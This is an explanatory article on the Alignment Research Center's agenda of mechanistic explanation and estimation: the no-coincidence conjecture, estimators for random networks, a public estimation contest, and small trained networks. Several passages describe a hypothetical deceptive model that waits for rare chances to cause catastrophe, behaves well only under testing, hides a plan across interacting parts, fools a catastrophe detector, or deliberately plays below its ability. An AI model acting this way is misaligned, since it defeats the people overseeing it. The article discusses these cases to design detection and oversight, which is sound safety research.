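If the conjecture is true, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks it is probably independent of ZFC, meaning that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it. A proof would have to rule out that, at some enormous size, an unstructured circuit has P by luck and the verifier misses it. That is extremely implausible, but ARC expects that mathematicians will never be able to prove it impossible. A proof that NP = coNP would rule it out, but ARC does not expect one.

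A refutation would also be hard to find, since it would imply P ≠ NP. It could not consist of a specific family of circuits together with a proof that they all have the property P. A verifier could use that proof as advice and check that a given circuit belongs to the family, so the family would not be a counterexample. ARC replies that a refutation could be less direct, since someone might prove that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying one family that defeats them all.

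Researchers could more easily examine a candidate verifier. ARC thinks it is realistic to find one that probably works, even if nobody can ever prove that it does. Critics could then try to build a circuit that has P by design and show that the candidate accepts no advice for it. They could also try to show that more than 1% of random circuits have an advice string that the candidate accepts. Success at either would rule out that candidate without refuting the conjecture, and repeated failure would be evidence for the candidate.

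A working verifier might still not be what ARC wanted. ARC concedes that its formal statement is weaker than the intended claim, because the advice string need not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. The seven-input test for circuits that always output 1 is one such verifier. ARC thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the current conjecture true than to make it false. This seems right, because the conjecture is false only if every possible verifier fails, so a single clever one would make it true.

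### What ARC would do after a refutation

ARC said that a refutation might lead it to change direction, but it assumed that the failure would not come from a wording mistake unrelated to explanations. After a refutation, someone would therefore have to decide whether such a mistake was the cause.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had to make such a decision about another conjecture in late 2026. By June of that year, Winer's overview for ARC gave a central place to the matching sampling principle (MSP), the claim that for any architecture some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling, on average over random instances. A mechanistic estimator predicts a network's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles sampled behaviour. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", which makes it difficult to have AI systems search for such estimators.

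*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find a formal substitute. The average of t random samples has an expected squared error proportional to 1/t. Adding up the errors for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this total finite, which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup over sampling. Researchers could then have used a finite total as the criterion in their search for good estimators.

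ARC found estimators that achieve this for several problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. After about six months of work, an internal OpenAI model disproved the general claim in a collaboration between the two organisations. ARC verified the counterexample in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The counterexample applies only to a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator reads its data. Extending it to the main conjecture may require a further assumption about computational difficulty, but Hilton and colleagues consider the main conjecture very likely false.

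The Lean check showed that the counterexample was valid, but not whether it exposed a serious obstacle or only a loophole in the wording. Hilton and colleagues studied the argument and decided that the obstacle was fundamental. They stopped prioritizing this line of research, which had taken about a person-year, and called the effort a strategic mistake, mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving the formal problem. They became only slightly less confident in the MSP and in ARC's overall agenda, because the counterexample does not contradict the weaker principle.

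Even if the conjecture had been true, a finite total error would have been an imperfect substitute for "mechanistic". Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which use evenly spread sample points instead of random ones, are not mechanistic, but they often have a finite total error too.

ARC changed course after this refutation but kept the broader belief it had meant the conjecture to formalize. Refuting the no-coincidence conjecture could be more damaging, because ARC has said its confidence in the whole agenda rests partly on that conjecture.

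## If the conjecture holds, what else must hold before a model is safe?

A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would be a theorem about reversible circuits, but the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan ends with a trained AI model that people can safely use. Winer's June 2026 overview for ARC describes how it hopes to get there. Researchers would monitor a network during training, detect structure as it forms, and convert that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would predict how often the model would fail catastrophically on the inputs it will receive in use, and developers would then train the model to lower that estimate.

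Five things have to be true for this to work:

1. Surprising behaviour in a trained network has an explanation. (Partly formalized: the no-coincidence conjecture is exact, but it covers only reversible circuits.)
2. Researchers can find the explanation at a cost comparable to that of training. (Partly formalized: ARC has a version with an exact time limit, but it contains the undefined word "mechanistic".)
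3. An algorithm can use the explanation to estimate the model's behaviour accurately. (Partly formalized: the accuracy target is exact, but the same undefined word appears.)
4. Somebody has specified which inputs matter and which outcomes are bad. (Informal for any model that deals with the real world.)
5. A model with a low estimated rate of bad outcomes is safe to use. (Informal.)

According to Winer, ARC still needs estimators that work for many kinds of network, tools for turning structure into advice, a way to handle real-world inputs, and something to align the model to. This list does not include the existence of explanations, although everything on it depends on them existing. The estimators would also have to do more than the conjecture's verifier, which only accepts or rejects a claim about property P. An estimator must produce numerical answers to many different questions about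 a network.

### Two uses for an explanation

ARC has two main uses in mind for these explanations, and Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, defines both. In low probability estimation (LPE), the aim is to estimate how often a model does something too rare to show up in samples. Suppose that a model M reads a project description x and proposes an action M(x). A catastrophe detector C outputs 1 if the action is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Wu assumes that C is reliable but too slow to run on every action. For inputs x drawn from a distribution D, the task is to estimate

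Pr[C(M(x)) = 1].

This matters most for a misaligned model that waits for a rare opportunity. If such a model causes a catastrophe once in a billion runs, a million test runs have a 99.9% chance of including no catastrophe.

Structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), C outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation establishes that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is the product of the three probabilities, 10⁻¹⁸. Researchers can estimate those three probabilities with about three million samples, while plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸.

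Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging outputs that look normal but were produced for an unusual reason. In the vault example, the camera usually shows a diamond after the model acts. Researchers look for an explanation π of why this happens on training inputs, where they are confident that the diamond really is safe. When the predicted picture for a new input x* also shows a diamond, an estimator uses π alone to estimate whether a diamond should appear. If it should not, the picture must have some other cause, such as a photograph in front of the camera, and the system rejects the action.

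The same test would reject a new, honest way of stopping a robber. Wu discusses possible ways to reduce these false alarms, but they depend on what counts as a harmful anomaly. Winer writes that nobody has turned MAD into a well-defined conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set MAD aside while working on explaining why models get low loss.

In both uses, the estimator's answers are numbers. In the discussion under his *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano considers a chess program that decides not to play well in certain positions. If asked how likely the program was to win, the estimator would give a lower number in those positions, but it would never output the words "it is not trying".

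### An explanation can exist and be too hard to find

The no-coincidence conjecture requires only that an advice string exists, so a proof of it would leave open how to find one. Some facts have short proofs that are very hard to find, and Wu gives satisfiable logical formulas as an example. The proof is an assignment of values that makes the formula true, but a formula with 300 variables has about 10⁹⁰ possible assignments, and no known algorithm finds a correct one in polynomial time for every satisfiable formula.

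ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls finding explanations the natural candidate for the organisation's main technical risk. Its argument for optimism supposes that an explanation of one behaviour of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needs no more parameters than the model's own 175 billion. A blind search for the explanation would then have no more candidates to try than a blind search for the model, so it would take no longer. If training instead improves the model through small random changes, each change might require only an equally small change to the explanation. ARC thought it very plausible that a similar argument could extend to gradient descent.

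ARC also described a case where the explanation is larger than the thing it explains. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to rules that fit into perhaps 200 bits. A correlation between cells might depend on a moving pattern of 250 cells, which could take more bits to describe than the rules. ARC replied that such a pattern can cause a large correlation only if it often appears by chance, so a search that simulates as many random cells as the model does would also find it. This led ARC to a looser conjecture, that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. ARC had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample.

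An explanation being the same size as the model is only weak evidence that it will be as easy to find, because developers find models by gradient descent, which is far faster than guessing 175 billion good weights. The explanation will be as easy to find only if gradient descent works equally well on explanations. Christiano calls this a bold hypothesis about how the effort of explaining a phenomenon grows compared with the effort of finding it. He takes some optimism from the fact that mathematicians have usually managed to explain the phenomena they found by hand. But ARC does not yet know how to set up the search for explanations of neural networks.

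In 2025 ARC stated the hope more precisely, in a version it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed into a network's weights. The seed fixes the starting weights and the random choice of training data. For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that takes the same seed, runs for at most a constant multiple of T's running time, and outputs an explanation π. A mechanistic estimator given π should have no more squared error than random sampling that uses a comparable amount of computing. If E takes as long as T, running both doubles the computing needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

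The estimator has to be accurate only on average, over random seeds and random questions about the network. ARC added the random questions because its first wording covered only one question, so π could meet the requirement by stating the answer. Because accuracy is also averaged over seeds, the estimator could still be badly wrong for a few training runs, and a developer might deploy the model from one of them.

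Unlike the verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture, this estimator also doesn't have to check its advice. Suppose that T tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. E can record this selection in π, but no short argument from the finished weights would confirm it. ARC lets the estimator rely on π here because E has followed the training. The verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture, by contrast, must reject 99% of random circuits whatever advice comes with them. Proving that conjecture would therefore not by itself establish the train-and-explain version.

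ARC considered the objection that it was merely moving all the difficulty of alignment into the problem of finding explanations. It replied that once explanations have a formal definition, finding them is a well-posed search problem, whereas people often struggle even to define what they want from an aligned AI. It also argued that if no efficient search can tell protecting the diamond from tampering with the camera, perhaps no efficient classifier could learn the difference even from perfectly labelled examples. In that case, the model itself might not represent the difference in any meaningful sense, and there would be nothing for ELK to elicit. ARC had no strong argument either way.

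### Why ARC plans to watch training

Indistinguishability obfuscation shows how large the gap between existence and discovery could be. It would scramble a program without changing what the program does. If two programs of the same length always gave the same outputs, nobody with realistic computing power could tell which one a scrambled version came from. Winer says most cryptographers believe such scrambling is possible, and points out that it could also apply to the algorithm in a neural network. Anyone who had only the finished weights might then have no hope of analysing them.

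Obfuscation is compatible with the claim that explanations exist, because the key to the scrambling could serve as advice, as with a disguised circuit. But it could make them practically impossible to find after the scrambling.

ARC's answer is to monitor training and record each structure as gradient descent adds it to the weights. Ordinary gradient descent may never hide an algorithm this thoroughly, but ARC wants its estimates to stay accurate even for a model optimized to make them wrong. Winer writes that ARC believes monitoring is necessary for that.

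Winer also suspects a connection between watching training and giving a short description of the process that produced the network. AlphaZero is a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself, without human data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a short program describes it completely. But running that program means repeating all of the training. Winer suggests that useful advice might consist of a series of programs, starting with this short one, each longer and faster than the last. Winer calls many of these ideas half-baked and says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

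David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, pointed out a practical problem with this plan. A company may keep adapting a base model it trained years earlier instead of training new ones. ARC would then have missed the part of training it most needed to see, and might have to ask the company to retrain from scratch.

### Deciding what to explain

In 2025 Matolcsi published a detailed critique of the plan, and ARC recommends the critique to readers who want to understand the objections. One of his main objections is about what he calls capacity allocation, which is how a search with a limited computing budget should divide its effort among all the things it could explain.

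A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding a theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search that rewards better explanations might therefore use its compute to rediscover Newton's theory, even though the model never learned it. This could take more compute than training did, and the search might run out before it reached the part of the model responsible for deception.

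The search could avoid this by accepting more facts without explanation. It has to accept some anyway, because a language model learns empirical regularities from data, such as "Obama" following "Barack", that nothing inside the model explains. But if the search also accepts without explanation that the model behaves well whenever people test it, the resulting explanation is useless for detecting a model that behaves well only during tests. Matolcsi saw no good plan for a scoring rule that would accept the "Obama" regularity unexplained and still break good behaviour down into its causes.

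ARC had considered using a catastrophe detector to direct the search for an explanation. The search would treat the model and the detector as a single system and explain why that system rarely reports a catastrophe. It could then work backwards from the detector to the relevant parts of the model. Matolcsi knew of no method for doing this.

Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to ARC as executive director, that the plan had changed and no longer seemed to need capacity allocation for explanations. ARC had previously imagined an estimator G(X|π) that estimates a quantity X using an explanation π of X. It now imagines a family of estimators Gₘ(X|π), where m is the computing budget. The explanation π can be empty for a random network, but for a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π of roughly a trillion parameters that helps answer typical questions about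 the whole network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice.

In an example from ARC, a circuit has 100 input bits, but only the first ten affect its output, and by chance it outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten. The explanation π records that only ten bits matter, but not the 49%, which has no deeper reason. The estimator finds that figure by running the circuit on all 1,024 settings. If m allows only 512 runs, it uses those results and assumes that half of the remaining settings give 1. Unstructured details like this take up computing time but no space in π, so nobody has to decide in advance which of them are worth explaining.

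This answer works for networks whose task is purely computational. Christiano no longer accepts brute facts in that case, so ARC could not excuse a failure by calling the unexplained behaviour an empirical regularity. A deceptive plan inside the network would count as learned structure, and π would have to cover it even if the plan had little effect on training performance.

Facts about apples and the Moon are harder for the reply to handle, because a model learns them from data. Christiano agrees that ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to represent. He proposes learning them much as the model does, with a preference for simple facts, so that the search picks up roughly what the model picked up. The search would then be no more likely to discover Newton's theory than the model was. ARC has not tested this, and Christiano wants to explain networks in purely computational settings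 first. He also acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, he says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks as exhaustively as it wants. Matolcsi no longer felt close enough to the research to respond in detail.

### What a low estimate would mean

Even if ARC can find explanations, its estimators must also be accurate about rare events. The MSP measures accuracy by squared error, which is a poor guide for such events. Suppose again that a model causes a catastrophe once in a billion runs. Sampling a million runs gives an estimate with an expected squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵. An algorithm that always answers zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸, a thousand times smaller, even though it never examines the model. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same general point with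 a combination lock that almost never opens.

Matching sampling is therefore not enough for low probability estimation (LPE). An estimator has to get the size of a small probability roughly right, so that it can distinguish one in a billion from zero. ARC expects estimators that match sampling in every case to do much better than sampling on structured networks, but this is a hope beyond the conjecture itself. The algorithm in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* provides some evidence for it on random networks, where it sometimes estimates probabilities to within 30% even when they are 100 times too small to detect with a comparable number of samples.

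An estimate that misses some structure could also be dangerously low. In the example with three conditions, the figure of 10⁻¹⁸ depends on the conditions being independent. If a deceptive model made all three happen together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Winer describes the general aim as breaking a network into simple pieces that cannot conspire. Pieces that each look harmless can still produce deception through their interactions.

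Developers would make this problem harder by training against the estimate, because gradient descent would favour any weights with a low estimate, including dangerous weights that the estimator misses. Winer wants an estimator that stays accurate even when models are trained against it. The train-and-explain statement comes close to meeting this requirement because it covers every training algorithm, but its guarantee holds only on average over training runs.

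Even an accurate estimate applies only to the inputs and catastrophes that someone has specified. A model more capable than the detector might fool it, and users might send the model inputs unlike those in D. Developers also have to decide how low the probability of catastrophe must be, which no conjecture in ARC's programme settles. A model that causes one catastrophe per billion actions and takes ten billion actions a year would cause about ten catastrophes a year.

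### How likely ARC's researchers think success is

Christiano, ARC's director, thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding good explanations of neural networks is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include handling models trained on real-world data. The no-coincidence conjecture therefore concerns the part of the plan he is most confident about.

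Matolcsi puts the full plan's chance of success at roughly zero. He reports that ARC staff usually gave it 10 to 20%, and Christiano's later figure is at the low end of that range. Matolcsi admits that his estimate may sound overconfident, but says that with so much at stake, anything higher would have been a reason to stay at ARC. His estimate therefore partly reflects a decision to trust his own reading of the arguments.

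In *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, Matolcsi writes that he soon got stuck when explaining the research to friends. He would say that ARC wanted to estimate probabilities only as well as the model knows them, and he had no answer when they asked what that meant. After 15 months at ARC, he could not tell whether the research was fundamentally unsound or he was still missing something basic. A colleague from ARC disagreed that the gap was basic, and said that finding out whether the objections were fatal would require studying the details.

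Hilton argues that the research is worthwhile whether or not the full plan works. He would count it as a success if ARC developed a formal framework for heuristic arguments and could apply it convincingly to neural networks. He expects such a framework to be useful for something, for much the same reason that fully understanding how a network works would be. On this view, LPE and MAD show that explanations could have applications, and ARC can revise both as it learns more.

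Matolcsi agreed that this would be exciting but doubted that it would avoid the problem of empirical regularities. After discussing this with others, Hilton conceded that Matolcsi was basically right about any realistic use in alignment, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The only exception they could think of was LPE where both the set of inputs and the catastrophe are formally defined, and they did not find it especially compelling. Hilton still thought it easier to develop formal explanations first, because the difficulties with real data should then become more concrete, but he accepted that ARC should work on both to some extent.

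## Do results about random circuits and networks carry over to trained ones?

The no-coincidence conjecture is about reversible circuits, and ARC's best estimation results are about neural networks with random weights, but developers use trained networks. To apply the theory to them, researchers need a version of the conjecture for neural networks, estimators that give a number instead of a yes or no, and a way to account for how training changes the weights.

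### Random networks that behave like random functions

Property P is a coincidence only because random reversible circuits behave almost like random permutations. A version of the conjecture for neural networks similarly needs random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, in their paper *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, work out which random networks meet this condition.

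Each layer of Dunbar and Aaronson's networks has n neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed activation function σ to it. Dunbar and Aaronson draw the weights independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, and scale the inputs and weights so that the weighted sums keep the same typical size from layer to layer.

Take two inputs, and let k be the correlation between their weighted sums at a neuron, over the random choice of weights. In a very wide network, k determines the correlation C(k) at the next layer. For uncorrelated inputs,

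C(0) = (mean of σ)² / (mean of σ²),

where both means are over a standard Gaussian. Uncorrelated inputs therefore stay uncorrelated exactly when σ has mean zero. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that if σ is also nonlinear, any other correlation strictly between −1 and 1 shrinks exponentially towards zero as the network gets deeper. If the mean is not zero, the correlation settles at a positive value.

ReLU, the most familiar activation function, fails this test. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added. A deep random ReLU network therefore maps most inputs to similar outputs, much as layers of AND gates merge different strings. GeLU, a smoother version of ReLU,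 fails too. The S-shaped function tanh passes because its positive and negative halves cancel. Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU also works. With that change, a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two.

The theorem relies on an approximation for wide networks that ignores terms of order 1/n². For all the remaining dependence between outputs to shrink exponentially with depth, the width generally has to grow exponentially with depth. At practical widths the dependence is only polynomially small, whereas Gay and colleagues proved that it is exponentially small for random reversible circuits.

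Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with depth proportional to log n. The inputs are the 2ⁿ lists of n numbers that are each 1 or −1, and a network has their version of property P if no input makes all n outputs negative. The verifier must meet the same two requirements as in ARC's version. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether such a verifier exists.

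As written, the property does not seem rare. Each output is equally likely to be positive or negative, so any one input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making all n outputs negative. With 2ⁿ inputs, a random network has on average exactly one such input. If inputs behaved independently, about 37% of random networks would have none. The verifier would have to accept those and still reject 99% of all networks, which is impossible. The statement would then be false for a reason unrelated to explanations, as ARC's first attempt with ordinary circuits was.

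A simple repair is to require only half of the outputs to be negative. That raises the average number of hits to 2^(n/2), so a network with none would look like a real coincidence. But the theorem would not prove that such networks are rare, because small dependences could add up over exponentially many inputs.

### Estimating without assuming that samples are typical

Suppose a network M with weights θ outputs a number, and we want the average output over random inputs. Running M on N random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of a single output. According to the matching sampling principle (MSP), for any architecture and any N, some mechanistic estimator has at most this error on average over random θ, and takes about as long as sampling.

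A stronger version covers every θ, including trained weights. ARC states that for every θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant times as long as θ, that lets the estimator match sampling on average over random questions about the network. ARC has made the most progress on the version for random networks, which needs no such explanation.

Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with the Liouville function λ. λ(n) equals 1 if the whole number n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For instance, λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion.

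Suppose we check 1,000 of these numbers and their λ values add up to 30. Sampling gives an estimate of 30/1,000 = 0.03, on the assumption that the other billion numbers resemble the ones checked. Winer's mechanistic estimator presumes that λ is 1 about half the time and that its values are uncorrelated, so its estimate before any checks is zero. Under that presumption, the 1,000 checks give no information about the other numbers, so the new estimate is 30/2³⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

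If the values of λ behave like coin flips, their true average is typically about 3 × 10⁻⁵ from zero, and the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times closer to it than the sampler's. Almost all of that accuracy comes from the initial presumption, and the estimator would be badly wrong if the presumption were false. Winer accepts this but argues that the failure would have a reason, which somebody could give to the estimator as advice.

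ARC gives a more extreme example. An estimator tries a hundred inputs to a function of n bits, and the function returns 1 on all of them, while a simple heuristic argument predicts an average of zero. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero even if the function always returns 1. In that case, sampling gives the right answer immediately. ARC's position is that there must be a short explanation of why the function always returns 1, and that the estimator may answer 1 only after receiving it. Not generalizing from the tested inputs would be useful against a model that behaves well whenever people test it. But without the right explanation, a mechanistic estimator can do far worse than sampling.

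### Cumulant propagation

Random networks are a case where no explanation is needed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain layered networks like those of Dunbar and Aaronson. Dunbar and Aaronson fix the inputs and average over random weights, whereas Wu and colleagues read the weights of one particular network and estimate its average output over random Gaussian inputs. They average over random weights only afterwards, to measure the method's accuracy.

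The average output of a single first-layer neuron is easy to calculate without running the network on any input. If the neuron has two inputs with weights 3 and 4, its weighted sum is Gaussian with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of a ReLU applied to that sum is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0.

Later layers are harder because ReLU outputs are not Gaussian and neurons that share inputs are correlated. Cumulant propagation tracks both with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the distribution of values is from Gaussian.

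The algorithm starts from the known cumulants of the inputs and works forward one layer at a time. An exact formula gives the cumulants after each layer's weighted sums. The algorithm then replaces the activation function with a polynomial that fits it well for roughly Gaussian inputs, and computes the new cumulants from the old ones. It drops most cumulants above a chosen order K, because there would otherwise be far too many. The first-order cumulant at the last layer is the estimate.

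Dropping terms is safe in a wide random network because the covariance between two different neurons is only about 1/√n. The variance of a single neuron does not shrink this way, so Wu and colleagues treat cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once separately and more precisely. Without this and a related correction, the error stops shrinking as the network gets wider.

With these corrections, Wu and colleagues prove that the squared error is at most proportional to 1/nᴷ for a fixed number of layers. To reach a squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each, or n²/ε² operations in total. Their basic algorithm needs about the same number. When ε² is at most about 1/n², a version that stores the cumulants more compactly needs about n/ε² operations, n times fewer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they believe they could extend it to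 others.

ARC tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they started to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the algorithms often do worse than sampling because ARC has not optimized the code.

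The cumulant method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the weighted sum exceeds 3, which makes the average a small probability. With enough compute for 5,695 samples, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,700. The cumulant method beat every alternative they tried down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than that.

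The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also matched sampling on random problems outside neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a general pattern of doing one step of a calculation exactly, then simplifying the result before the next step so it doesn't grow too large. Cumulant propagation follows this pattern, and so does ARC's method for estimating the permanent of a random table of 0s and 1s.

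### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on these results. Contestants could use any method to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed budget of operations. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

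AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* says that Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that the benefit of tracking third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at a depth of 32. With the usual weight scaling, errors in the estimated averages don't fade from one layer to the next, so they accumulate.

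*Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that its team put most of its effort into an analytic estimator because the team had misread a table and thought the estimator was beating sampling. When the team finally ran a plain sampler through the official scoring program, the sampler beat the estimator by a factor of 4.4. Other contestants used analytic estimates to support sampling. One used them to cancel some of a sampler's random error at the sixth layer, which made the sampler 2.4 times as efficient.

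For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of these methods grows with the ratio of depth to width, as (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers of width n. This ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2, so for K = 3 the error should fall by a factor of 512, ignoring constants. The ratio was also 1/64 in the four-layer networks on which ARC's own algorithms had done well.

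*Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a cumulant method that scored about 200 times better than sampling on the Phase 2 networks. 504aldo, a one-person team, was ranked around tenth in September 2026, before submissions closed on 17 October. Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction. The method includes a small table of constants that 504aldo fitted to eight of the contest's public networks, so part of its accuracy comes from tuning to the contest's distribution of weights.

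These results are consistent with ARC's theorem, under which mechanistic methods have an advantage at sufficient width for any fixed depth. They do not show that mechanistic methods are better in general, because the organizers chose a shape that favoured those methods. The Phase 1 results do not refute the MSP, which is only the claim that a good estimator exists, because contestants had just a few weeks to find one. Wu and colleagues list matching sampling at large depth as an open problem, along with narrow networks and weights that are not independent or not Gaussian.

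### Why trained weights are different

*Mechanistic Probability Estimation* lists three settings that interest ARC: random instances, worst-case instances where the estimator gets an ideal advice string, and trained instances where an algorithm learns the advice during training. ARC's theorems and the contest concern random instances, but a safety application needs results for trained ones.

We can infer little about trained networks from an average over random ones. An estimator with an average squared error of one in a million could still have a squared error of 1 on one network in a million, and trained networks are far rarer than that among random ones. For example, if there are ten possible labels, guessing would label 1,000 pictures correctly with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A network trained to do this could be very atypical with almost no effect on the average.

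The no-coincidence conjecture is better suited to trained networks than the estimation theorems are, because its verifier must accept some advice for every circuit with property P, however unusual the circuit is. The estimation theorems have no equivalent guarantee for unusual networks. In the conjecture, the random distribution matters only for the requirement that 99% of random circuits have no acceptable advice. A proof of the conjecture would therefore make it more plausible that advice exists for trained networks, but it would not extend cumulant propagation to them.

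Cumulant propagation fails on trained networks because it drops terms that can become large when training makes neurons strongly correlated. In a random network of width 256, the correlation between two neurons is around 1/16, so a term that depends on its cube is around 1/4,000 and the algorithm can drop it. If training raises the correlation to 0.9, the cube is 0.73 and dropping the term may ruin the estimate. ARC expects certain higher-order cumulants to become important in trained networks for similar reasons.

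Wu and colleagues may have seen a mild form of this problem. Their estimates change smoothly with the weights, so they could train a network using the estimates instead of samples. They trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have got worse as the trained network became less random.

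### Supplying the difference as advice

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the results for random networks are part of the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice after each step of gradient descent, so that the advice always specifies which departures from randomness the estimator should track.

The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. Suppose training adds the same pattern to the weights of every neuron in a layer. The neurons become strongly correlated, so an estimator designed for independent weights would be inaccurate. If the advice contains the pattern, the estimator can subtract it, treat the rest as random, and add the pattern's effect separately. Storing the pattern once also takes less space than repeating it for every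 neuron, so ARC thinks of such advice as a way to compress the weights.

ARC does not think this idea works quite as stated. A network might begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, to its own weights. The structure that matters could then be in the function's output, and a short description of the weights would miss it.

The plan also depends on the no-coincidence principle. Winer gives the example of a network whose behaviour is many standard deviations from what an estimator for random networks predicts. ARC thinks such a coincidence must have a structural reason, and the advice should contain that reason. If some trained networks behaved this way for no structural reason, ARC would have no advice to give the estimator.

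In 2025 ARC studied a simple trained network with one very wide hidden layer. Only the second layer of weights was trained, and the first stayed random. ARC approximated the network with a polynomial and used its coefficients as the advice, which the researchers believed an algorithm could learn during training. The estimator then had to sum an infinite series built from those coefficients. ARC could do this by brute force when the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for other cases. Winer's admission that ARC fully understands no non-trivial example came later, in June 2026.

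Research on random instances might still lead to methods for structured ones. Some randomly chosen short programs will have interesting structure. A particular 20-bit program comes up about once in a million draws, so an estimator that is always badly inaccurate on it can't reduce its average squared error much below one in a million. To match sampling at every level of precision, the estimator would eventually have to be accurate on every program, and it would have to find the structure without help. ARC calls this version of the MSP "arguably bold" and suggests testing it on recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, because random ones are much more likely to contain interesting structure than random MLPs.

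### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how far ARC is from handling trained networks in practice. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. ARC uses "explanation" to mean a mechanistic estimate of how often such a network is right.

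| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | wrong about once in 13,000 | full, and much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly as efficient as sampling, and probably full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial, with no estimate that competes with sampling |

The smallest of these networks has to pick the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions of the plane contains the input. In four of the regions, the network is always right if the coefficient required for that region is the larger one, and ARC checked that it is. In the other two, the network is accurate only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only in a thin sliver where x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal.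 The size of the sliver gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

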